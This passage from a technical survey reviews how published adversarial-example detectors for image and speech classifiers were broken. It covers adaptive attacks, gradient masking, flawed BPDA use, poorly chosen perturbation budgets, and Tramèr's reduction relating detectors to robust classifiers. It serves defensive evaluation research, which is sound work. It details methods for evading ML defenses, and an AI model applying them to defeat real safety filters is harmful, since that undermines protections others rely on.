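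Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack reused the combined function $G$ from their attack on Gong and colleagues' detector, replacing the detector's logit with $U(x)$ minus the threshold. The dropout test still detected 60 percent of the resulting examples. The problem was again one of scale, because $U$ is based on probabilities instead of logits, and no single value of the constant $c$ worked throughout the search.

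They then removed $U$ from the loss. They sampled $K$ copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and minimized the average C&W loss over the copies:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j(x').$$

If every sampled copy gives the target label, other random choices will probably give it too, so the predictions agree and $U$ is small. The attack averages a logit-based loss over the copies, as in EOT, and succeeded 98 percent of the time.

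The 60 percent detection rate was therefore due to the first attack's poor loss function, but the randomness did provide some protection. On MNIST, the second attack needed a mean $L_2$ distortion of 3.68, compared with 2.05 for an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, it needed 1.1, compared with 0.169. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, although the CIFAR-10 changes were still too small to see. They explained that an image that works for nearly every random choice is about as hard to make as one that transfers to a different network.

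### Distances to the nearest neighbors

Ma and colleagues' *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed a score based on how an image's distances to its neighbors grow. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbor in a batch of clean images, measured on a hidden layer's activations, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is approximately

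$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(r_k(x) / r_i(x)\big)}.$$

The score is high when all $k$ neighbors are about equally far away. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a score of about 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. Ma and colleagues found higher scores for adversarial examples than for clean images and trained a simple classifier on the scores from all layers.

Ma et al. tested their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) score by adding an LID penalty to the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss, and the attack never succeeded. C&W sets no limit on distortion, so this failure suggested that the search had become stuck. Athalye et al. traced the problem to the choice of neighbors. The gradient shows how to change the distances to the current $k$ nearest neighbors, but a good solution may involve different neighbors, about which the gradient gives no information.

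Athalye and colleagues ignored the LID detector and ran an attack that produced high-confidence adversarial examples within an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.015, without using BPDA or any other repair. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2 percent, and the detector accepted 97 percent of the adversarial examples, compared with 98 percent of clean images. Their main table instead lists 5 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and they do not explain the difference. Ma and colleagues told them that LID was not meant as a defense, so the result refutes its use as a detector rather than a security claim.

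Oblivious attacks rarely succeed where adaptive ones fail. In this case, misleading gradients made the adaptive test uninformative, but the detector was weak because it had learned a trace of low-confidence attacks. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) notes that the C&W examples used to train the detector had a confidence parameter of zero. Training it on a mixture of confidence levels gave poor detection at every level.

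Researchers still use the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) score. *GeoDetect* (2026) applies LID and nearest-neighbor distances to models that combine images and text, and its adaptive attacks include the LID score in their loss. Ma and colleagues also included the score in their attack's loss, so this kind of attack still needs a check that its gradients help it evade the detector.

### A classifier that sometimes mislabels clean images

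In 2019, Yingzhen Li and colleagues published a generative classifier, which scores each class by how well a model of that class accounts for the image. For every class, one network produces ten random codes for the image, and two others reconstruct the image and its label from each code. The class's score combines the errors in the reconstructed image and label with two terms for how probable the code is. A separate test rejects images with unusual class probabilities.

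Standard attacks with more steps and more random samples did not work, so Tramèr and colleagues tried random noise. After a few thousand attempts per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50 percent. The classifier's randomness was responsible, although noise that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail usually suggests gradient masking. When they submitted the same clean image repeatedly, the classifier mislabeled it 5 to 10 percent of the time. An attacker could therefore succeed by resubmitting an unaltered image, which makes a success rate over many attempts hard to interpret.

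Tramèr and colleagues then compared the four terms of the score and found that only the label error differed much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone and raised the number of random codes from 10 to 100 to get steadier gradients. The original classifier, which used ten codes, had an accuracy below 5 percent on the resulting images for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although the attack did not target the rejection test, the test caught only 20 percent of the MNIST examples and 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 examples.

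On CIFAR-10, the classifier takes its input from a hidden layer of an ordinary, fixed network rather than directly from pixels. An attack that matched that layer's activations to those of a clean image from another class fooled both the classifier and the rejection test every time, without having to handle the four terms or the random codes.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four signs of masked gradients and report that every case they knew of showed at least one:

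- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck.
- Attacks without access to the defense's gradients do better than white-box attacks. One 2018 defense kept 80 percent accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67 percent against examples made for a different network.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
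- An attack with no limit on distortion does not always succeed.

Unexpected differences between similar attacks can also be a sign of gradient masking. *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) studied programs that distinguish generated images from photographs. Momentum usually helps iterative attacks, but here an attack with momentum did no better than one without it and much worse than PGD. PGD differed from the plain iterative attack only in its random starting point. Gradients were nearly zero at the original image, and a random start made them larger.

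These signs are reasons to investigate, but a detector that shows none of them may still mask gradients. A designer can also run an attack that needs no gradients, as *A Few Large Shifts* does. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which proposes another detector, recommends combining diverse attacks with diagnostic tests to distinguish real robustness from failed optimization.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used two such diagnostic tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The defense classifies an image by combining predictions from several layers on randomly altered copies at different resolutions. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, but the loss became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. For the second test, Zhang and colleagues planted adversarial examples, as Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed, and the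 designers' attack passed only 60 percent of the time.

The defense combines its layers' predictions by subtracting maximum scores and taking the third-highest result for each class. Zhang and colleagues replaced this step with a simple average, attacked the modified system and tested the resulting adversarial images on the original. The table gives accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. Each row after the second builds on the attack in the row above.

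| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Made on the version that takes an average | 32.6% |
| EOT | 27.5% |
| More random samples, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The defense's low final accuracy shows that its gradients were not reliable evidence against masking, although they had seemed meaningful. Starting from a blank image and raising the score for "cat" had produced catlike features.

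Attack code can have errors too. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' attack measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the total change exceeded the budget. The defense's designer found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

### Faults in the gradient code

A method for getting around masked gradients can also mask them. Sabre, an input filter by Diallo and Patras, was already differentiable, but its evaluation wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced the filter's useful gradients with the worse ones of the identity function. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, removed the wrapper, and the defense failed. Diallo and Patras then released three revisions, and Carlini broke each with a small change.

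| Release | Problem | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unneeded BPDA | Removed it | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Rounding step with a reversed gradient | Added BPDA | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Third | Rounding step with a zero gradient | Skipped rounding during the attack | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

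The reversed gradient in the second release came from an attempt to make rounding differentiable. Between jumps, the function subtracts $(1 + e)x$ from $x$, where $e$ is a small constant. The resulting slope is $-e$, so an attack that follows the gradient moves each pixel the wrong way. The rounding gave some real protection on MNIST, where it turned every pixel black or white. But Carlini notes that attacks had previously succeeded only 13 percent of the time against such rounding alone, so Sabre was less robust than its rounding step would have been by itself.

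One warning sign in the original results was that accuracy on a speech dataset rose from 83.57 percent without an attack to 95.68 percent under 20 steps of PGD. The designers replied that the filter becomes stronger when it finds more noise, which could explain why PGD helped the classifier. But an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack cannot be higher than accuracy without one.

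BPDA has also given misleading results for diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model before classification. These purifiers are randomized and run for many steps, and storing every step to compute the full gradient takes a lot of memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers therefore treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's poor performance here to the larger changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression change a clean image only slightly, so the identity is a reasonable approximation of them in the backward pass.

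DiffPure, the best-known of these purifiers, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64 percent on CIFAR-10. According to *ADBM* (2024), DiffPure's designers approximated the gradient with a method that later researchers found to be flawed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest, and combined this with EOT. Under this attack, DiffPure and another purifier, GDMP, did worse than their designers had claimed. *ADBM* found that an earlier evaluation had computed the full gradient but still used too few attack steps or random samples.

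## Perturbation budgets that are too large or too small

Even an attack with good gradients gives a misleading result if the evaluator sets the wrong perturbation budget $\epsilon$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a change within this budget preserves the image's true class. If the budget is too large for that assumption to hold, no detector can do well, so a good result means that the attack missed something. If the budget is tiny, an ordinary classifier does well without any detector.

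### When the budget reaches another class

Suppose a clean picture of a 7 lies within $\epsilon$ of a clean picture of a 1. An attacker who starts from the 1 can submit the 7 unaltered. The classifier labels it 7, which is wrong for the starting image, so the attack succeeds if the detector accepts it. But the 7 is a clean input, so a detector that rejects it produces a false positive. If every image has such a neighbor, and the neighbors are typical clean images, the detection rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold and the AUC is 0.5.

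*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), by Raghuram and colleagues, used a budget that was too large. According to Tramèr, the paper claimed that its detector missed at most 5 percent of adversarial MNIST digits at a false positive rate of up to 20 percent, under an adaptive attack with an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. It made a similarly strong claim for CIFAR-10. A budget of 8.9 is enough to turn 79 black pixels completely white, and is more than four times the average distance that C&W needed on an unprotected MNIST network. Tramèr points out that it is also much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class.

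At a 20 percent false positive rate, the detector accepts about 80 percent of clean digits, so substituting a clean digit should work about 80 percent of the time when one is in range. If more than about 6 percent of test digits have a neighbor in range, substitution alone succeeds more often than the claimed 5 percent. The true share must be well above 6 percent, because the average distance is much smaller than the budget. The published attack evidently missed easy successes, so its failure is not evidence that the detector is strong.

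A designer could object that swapping a 1 for a 7 is not an attack, because the system labels the 7 correctly. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) supports this objection by defining an input as adversarial only if the classifier disagrees with human judgment of that input and the input does not occur naturally. But an evaluator who adopts this definition would need people to look at the altered images to find out which attacks succeeded. A distance budget can replace that check only if it is too small to change the true class.

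A classifier without a detector reaches its limit at a smaller budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the $L_\infty$ budget is 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from gray. The classifier has to give the square one label, which is wrong for images from every other class. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy under attack is at most 10 percent.

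An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform gray square, but a detector can reject the square because no clean digit looks like one. To defeat the detector by substitution, the attacker has to reach a clean image of another class. Two MNIST digits of different classes are usually almost 1 apart in $L_\infty$, because some pixel is white in one and black in the other. So a detection claim at 0.5, such as the one Tramèr lists for Grosse and colleagues, could hold in principle, although the same claim for a plain classifier could not. More generally, if clean images of two classes are a distance $D$ apart, a classifier must fail on one of them once the budget reaches $D/2$, because the attacker can reach the midpoint from both. A detector can reject the midpoint, so substitution works only once the budget reaches $D$.

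### Removing the limit altogether

Substitution can also test the attack. With no limit on distortion, an attacker can replace the input with any clean example of the target class that the system accepts and labels correctly. Every usable system accepts some, so an unlimited attack should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues treat any lower rate as a sign that the attack needs improving. For example, the Defense-GAN paper tested a defense that replaces each image with a generated one, running C&W on MNIST with no distortion limit. The attack caused errors on only 30 percent of attempts against the most vulnerable model and less than 5 percent against the strongest. These low rates suggested that the attack's search was failing, because even the strongest model would have mislabeled a 1 that the attacker had redrawn as a 7.

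The clearest case among detectors is Temporal Dependency, a 2019 detector by Yang and colleagues for attacks on speech recognition. These attacks usually alter a recording so that the system transcribes it as a phrase the attacker chose. The detector compares the transcript of a recording's opening part with the start of the full transcript. It counts the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, ignoring spaces, and rejects the recording if there are too many. The version that is hardest to attack sets the length of the opening part at random, between 20 and 80 percent of the recording.

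One of Yang and colleagues' three adaptive attacks had no limit on distortion but still failed on some recordings. This alone made Tramèr and colleagues confident that the evaluation contained an error.

Tramèr and colleagues' own version of the attack succeeded every time. It pushes the transcript of the recording's opening toward the beginning of the target phrase. Pushing it toward the beginning of the current full transcript would have made fooling the detector conflict with fooling the transcription, because the full transcript doesn't match the target phrase for much of the search. Once a recording fools both, the attack lowers the allowed distortion and searches again. Because the detector cuts the recording at a random point, they attacked openings of a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recording at the same time, and found that the results also held for lengths in between.

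Yang and colleagues seem to have based their attack on an older speech attack, which may have caused the original failure. The older attack starts with a loose distortion limit and lowers it by 10 percent after each success. A starting limit loose enough to fool the transcription might be too tight to fool the detector as well, in which case the nominally unlimited attack would report a failure.

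When an attack always succeeds, its success rate gives no information about the defense, so Tramèr and colleagues reported the distortion instead. The detector raised the median distortion from 41 to 46, making the attack 12 percent harder by this measure, but the increase was less than 0.01 percent of the available range.

The unlimited-budget test is informative only when an attack fails it. An attack that always substitutes a different recording passes, even though it is useless at any realistic budget.

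### Budgets too small to matter

Meng and Chen's MagNet, a defense that combines a detector with a filter, scored perfectly in all four of its MNIST tests with a fixed $L_\infty$ budget. The score is the share of altered digits that the system either rejected or labeled correctly.

| Attack | $L_\infty$ budget | Classifier alone | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.005 | 96.8% | 100% |
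| Fast gradient sign | 0.010 | 91.1% | 100% |
| Iterative | 0.005 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Iterative | 0.010 | 72.0% | 100% |

Meng and Chen tested MagNet on MNIST with $L_\infty$ budgets of 0.005 to 0.010. The standard budget of 0.3 is 30 to 60 times as large. In an 8-bit image, a budget of 0.005 lets each pixel change by only one gray level. The classifier alone classified most of these attacks correctly, so they barely tested MagNet. Other experiments in the paper gave better evidence. The $L_\infty$ budgets on CIFAR-10 were between 0.010 and 0.050, close to the customary 0.031, and Meng and Chen also used C&W attacks that reduced the unprotected classifier's accuracy to zero.

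A small budget is a problem only for a paper that proposes a defense. When Bryniarski and colleagues broke detectors at a budget of 0.01, the small budget made their result more convincing. If a defense claims to resist $L_2$ changes of up to 1.5, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* counts an attack as a break only if it stays below 1.5. A claim at a small budget can therefore be correct but of little use, which is why the checklist includes justifying the budget as well as stating it.

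### Low-confidence and high-confidence examples

C&W has no fixed budget, but it can also make a test too easy. With its confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 0, it produces low-confidence examples, which the classifier only just assigns to the target class. A larger $\kappa$ produces high-confidence examples.

Low-confidence examples are sensible for testing an unprotected network because they show how little change is enough to fool it. They are also the easiest to undo, since a small disturbance can push them back across the decision boundary. Li and Li's blurring filter stopped most of them, but Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence examples with three times the distortion could get past it, even when the attacker ignored the filter. Higher confidence also helps against a detector whose parameters the attacker doesn't know. Examples made to fool one copy of Feinman and colleagues'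 dropout test on MNIST transferred to another copy 90 percent of the time, and this rose to 98 percent with 15 percent more distortion.

The highest-confidence attack is not always the hardest to defend against. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They learn to reconstruct clean images well. The detector rejects an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. If the detector accepts the image, the "reformer" passes the reconstruction to the classifier instead of the original.

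At low $\kappa$, an adversarial image is close to a clean one, so the detector tends to accept it, but the reconstruction usually removes the adversarial change. As $\kappa$ rises, the reconstruction removes less of the change, but the image also becomes less like a clean one and the detector is more likely to reject it. Accuracy can dip at intermediate $\kappa$, where the reconstruction has begun to fail but the detector does not yet reject the images. Meng and Chen saw this dip on CIFAR-10 when they varied $\kappa$ from 0 to 100 for an attacker unaware of MagNet, although accuracy stayed above 80 percent throughout. A test at only one end of the range would have missed it.

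Meng and Chen tested MagNet less thoroughly against an attacker who knows its design but not its trained parameters. C&W attacks a single network, so they removed the detectors and attacked the reformer alone. They considered it unfair to include high-confidence examples without detectors to catch them, so they tested only at $\kappa = 0$. The defense picked one of eight autoencoders at random. Examples made for one autoencoder almost always fooled it, but accuracy was above 90 percent when the defense used a different one. Overall accuracy was about 81 percent, roughly what one would expect if the attacker succeeded only by guessing the right autoencoder.

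Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked the complete defense with the same limited knowledge. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for the smallest change that fooled the classifier and the detectors with all of them. They set $\kappa$ to 1 to help the examples transfer. The attack succeeded 99 percent of the time on MNIST and 100 percent on CIFAR-10. Raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 is a small change, so attacking many autoencoders at once probably contributed more to the success. Meng and Chen's examples had to fool only one autoencoder, at the lowest possible confidence, so there was little reason to expect them to work on others.

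Varying $\kappa$ is not enough if the attack is otherwise a poor fit. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, returned to the attacker who knows nothing about MagNet and varied $\kappa$ from 0 to 40 on MNIST in steps of 5. The best C&W attack succeeded 10 percent of the time, at $\kappa = 15$, inside the dip. They then tried the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds the $L_1$ distance, the sum of all the pixel changes, to what C&W minimizes:

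$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + c \cdot \ell(x').$$

The extra term keeps the attack from changing unimportant pixels. At the same confidence, EAD succeeded 90 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10, the highest success rates were 52 percent for C&W and 80 percent for EAD.

Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and could not reproduce its published performance, so the original detector might have done better. EAD's successful examples were also further from the original images, with an average $L_2$ distance of 2.80 on MNIST compared with 1.48 for C&W. The gap between the attacks might be smaller at a common $L_2$ budget.

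### Large percentages of small distances

Papers that measure distortion often report the percentage by which a defense increased it. Metzen and colleagues' detector raised the average $L_2$ distortion on CIFAR-10 by 34 percent, from 0.169 to 0.227, but Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered images from the originals.

The table compares this with three other results. The last column shows how much each pixel value would have changed, in gray levels out of 255, if the attack had spread each distance evenly over the image.

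| Defense | Dataset | $L_2$ without | $L_2$ with | Increase | Gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% | 1.4 to 2.1 |
| Dropout test | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 1.1 | 551% | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| Density score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% | 19 to 35 |

The dropout test produced by far the largest percentage, yet the changes to CIFAR-10 images remained invisible. The density score produced a much smaller percentage, but the changes to MNIST digits became just noticeable.

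The distortion needed to fool an unprotected network also varies from one network to another. In Carlini and Wagner's two 2017 papers on these defenses, their attack needed average distances between 0.169 and 0.56 on unprotected CIFAR-10 networks. Replacing one unprotected network with another could therefore change the distortion by far more than adding Metzen and colleagues' detector did.

Percentages are useful for comparing the same network with and without a defense, because this removes that variation. Carlini and Wagner used them to compare two defenses. Training the classifier on noisy images increased distortion by 20 to 30 percent, and adversarial training increased it by considerably more. But readers can't tell from a percentage whether the new distance is large enough to matter, so a paper should give the distances as well.

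### Plotting success against the budget

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that results are hard to compare when some papers report the success rate at one budget and others report the median distance. A curve of success rate against budget shows both. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses such curves because results at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a defense's full behavior. The 2019 checklist also recommends them, and asks for the budget axis to extend until the attack succeeds every time.

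For a detector, the success rate to plot is SR@N, with the false positive rate fixed at N percent. With a minimum-distance attack such as C&W, one search per image gives the whole curve. If $d_i$ is the smallest distance at which the attack succeeded on image $i$, the success rate over $n$ images is

$$S(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[d_i \le \epsilon],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. PGD needs a separate run at each budget.

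Suppose an attack succeeds on five images at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5, an average of 0.5. Adding a detector doubles the largest distance to 3.0 and leaves the others unchanged. The average rises by 60 percent to 0.8, although four of the five images are as easy to attack as before. A curve of attack success rate against perturbation budget would show this, because it is identical with and without the detector at budgets below 1.5.

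*Evaluating the Evaluators* compares attacks by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. If the budget axis extends far enough, this area equals the average of the distances $d_i$. The area therefore omits the same information as the average, and an evaluator should publish the curve itself.

A curve also makes a weak attack easier to spot. Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defense without a detector, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Its designers' attack left 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 1 percent at 0.015, so the true accuracy at 0.031 was at most 1 percent.

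The budget axis should use the distance that the attack limits or minimizes. If PGD changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the $L_2$ distance is 1.74, about ten times the 0.169 that C&W needed on an unprotected network. Plotting those PGD results by $L_2$ distance would make the network look ten times as robust as it is. The checklist suggests starting with PGD for $L_\infty$, C&W for $L_2$ and EAD for $L_1$. Feinman and colleagues' average $L_2$ distance of 2.70 on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that minimized $L_0$, so it is a poor estimate of the smallest $L_2$ change that would have been enough.

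## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

Researchers found most of the errors described so far only by building better attacks, which takes time and expertise. In 2022 Tramèr published a quicker check, which compares a detector's reported results with those of robust classifiers. These classifiers cannot reject an input and have to label altered images correctly. Researchers have tested them more strictly than detectors, so their results are a more reliable standard.

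Tramèr compares claims about two hypothetical defenses for CIFAR-10. Defense A is a classifier with a claimed accuracy of 90 percent under $L_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255. Defense B can also reject inputs, and its claimed accuracy is 90 percent at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the claim for A, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 percent at 4/255. The claim for B is harder to judge, since many people consider detection the easier task and no detector has lasted long enough to serve as a baseline. Tramèr proved that the two claims are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter.

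### Robust accuracy with detection

The comparison needs a measure that works for both kinds of defense. Let $F(x)$ be the output of the whole system, which is the label $f(x)$ if the detector accepts $x$ and $\bot$ if it rejects $x$. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean input $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$F(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad F(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le \epsilon.$$

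Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean inputs that meet both conditions, and robust risk with detection is the share that fail at least one. The first condition prevents a system from scoring well by rejecting everything. A classifier without a detector never outputs $\bot$, so its robust accuracy with detection equals its ordinary robust accuracy.

### From a detector to a classifier

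Suppose a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90 percent at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr's theorem states that there is then a classifier, with no option to reject, whose robust accuracy is at least 90 percent at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, return the label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
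3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

The proof is short. Take a clean image $x$ on which the detector is robust at $\epsilon$, and let the attacker move it to some $\hat{x}$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

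$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

The detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, so it assigns the label $y$ to every image it accepts within $\epsilon$ of $x$. This includes any $\hat{x}$ accepted in step 1. The new classifier is therefore right on every image on which the detector was robust. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's, because it returns the same label for every clean image the detector accepts.

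Error-correcting codes work in the same way. Suppose a sender encodes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits in 000, the receiver sees something that is not a codeword and knows there was an error. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest codeword. That works for one flip, since 010 is closest to 000, but not for two, since 011 is closest to 111. The code can detect two errors but correct only one. In general, a code that detects $n$ errors can correct $n/2$, rounded down. In the theorem, clean images correspond to codewords and the attacker's change corresponds to noise.

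The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no further training data, so any limit on what classifiers can learn from a given amount of data also limits detectors. If no classifier can exceed a certain robust accuracy at distance $\epsilon$ on some task, then no detector can exceed it at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's paper gives $\epsilon/2$ for the detector in this corollary, but the theorem supports $2\epsilon$.) Limits due to computing time do not carry over, because the new classifier may take far too long to run.

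### From a classifier to a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, the detector runs it on $\hat{x}$ and rejects $\hat{x}$ if it finds any image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that gets a different label.

Suppose the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$. The detector then accepts $x$, since the classifier assigns $y$ to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector also accepts some $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, then the classifier assigns $f(\hat{x})$ to every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so $f(\hat{x}) = y$. The detector can therefore accept $\hat{x}$ only if the classifier labels it correctly.

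This argument needs a midpoint, which always exists for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ but may not exist for $L_0$. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both. The statement of the theorem allows any metric, so it is slightly broader than its proof.

The converse, building a detector from a robust classifier, lowers clean accuracy because the detector rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust. RobustBench is a public ranking of robust classifiers, and *Initial Query*, a test question on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes an older copy of its CIFAR-10 table. The top classifier in that copy, from 2023, labels 93.27 percent of clean images correctly and 71.07 percent under attack. A detector built from it would cover twice the distance, but it would accept and correctly label only about 71 percent of clean images.

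Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, built a practical version of this detector that uses PGD to look for differently labeled neighbors. To limit the loss of clean accuracy, they used a much smaller search radius than the theorem requires. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, which they chose so that the detector would reject about 5 percent of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly. With a search radius of $r$, the midpoint argument requires a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon - r$ (or at $r$, if that is larger). To cover a budget of 8/255, the classifier would have to be robust at about 6.6/255 instead of 4/255, so most of the benefit of the factor of two is lost.

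Chen and colleagues attacked their detector with adaptive attacks, some of which used BPDA to approximate gradients through the PGD step. Its robust accuracy with detection was 57.1 percent at 8/255 and 21.9 percent at 16/255. A similarly trained classifier that simply rejected low-confidence images reached 50.0 and 15.1 percent.

### Turning published rates into a claim

Few detector papers report robust accuracy with detection, but many report enough to estimate it. A system fails on an image only if it rejects the clean version, misses an altered version, or mislabels the clean version. Adding up the rates for these failures gives

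$$\text{robust risk with detection} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} + \text{clean error},$$

where the false negative rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector misses. The sum counts some images twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects. The designers' real claim may therefore be stronger than the estimate, which makes the check lenient.

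The CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5 percent. Under an adaptive attack with an $L_2$ budget of 4, it missed at most 19 percent of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of up to 20 percent. These three rates add up to 44 percent, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56 percent. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56 percent robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10 percent.

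The claim also looks too strong compared with the results of the later detector by Chen and colleagues, which Raghuram also worked on. An $L_\infty$ change of 16/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an $L_2$ distance of at most 3.5, so a detector that is robust on 56 percent of images at an $L_2$ distance of 4 is robust on at least 56 percent at an $L_\infty$ distance of 16/255. The later detector reached 21.9 percent at that $L_\infty$ distance, even with the advantage of a robust classifier underneath.

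A 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues gives a similar result. Its published rates imply 75 percent robust accuracy at an $L_2$ distance of 2.9, which in turn implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30 percent.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the check to fourteen published detectors. For CIFAR-10, he compared them with a 2021 classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues, trained without outside data. The claimed results for twelve of the fourteen implied a more robust classifier than the best available, and none of the twelve papers mentioned this. Tramèr likens this pattern to one of the warning signs that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives for mistaken mathematical proofs, in which the method seems to prove something much stronger that the authors never discuss.

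Other researchers had already attacked eight of the fourteen detectors in the re-evaluations from 2017 to 2020. For each paper, the table compares the implied robust accuracy with detection to the best classifier's accuracy at half the distance.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Detector's implied accuracy | Classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | $L_\infty$, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
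| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | $L_2$, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Yingzhen Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

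Stronger attacks had already beaten all eight detectors at least partly, and the check flags seven of them. That is a good record, but Tramèr designed the check after the attacks and had worked on the 2020 round himself. The table also contains no detector that survived, so it can't show how often the check would raise a false alarm. Some of the margins are small. The claim by Yu and colleagues exceeds the classifier by two percentage points, which would not look like a breakthrough, yet Tramèr and colleagues reduced that defense to less than 1 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

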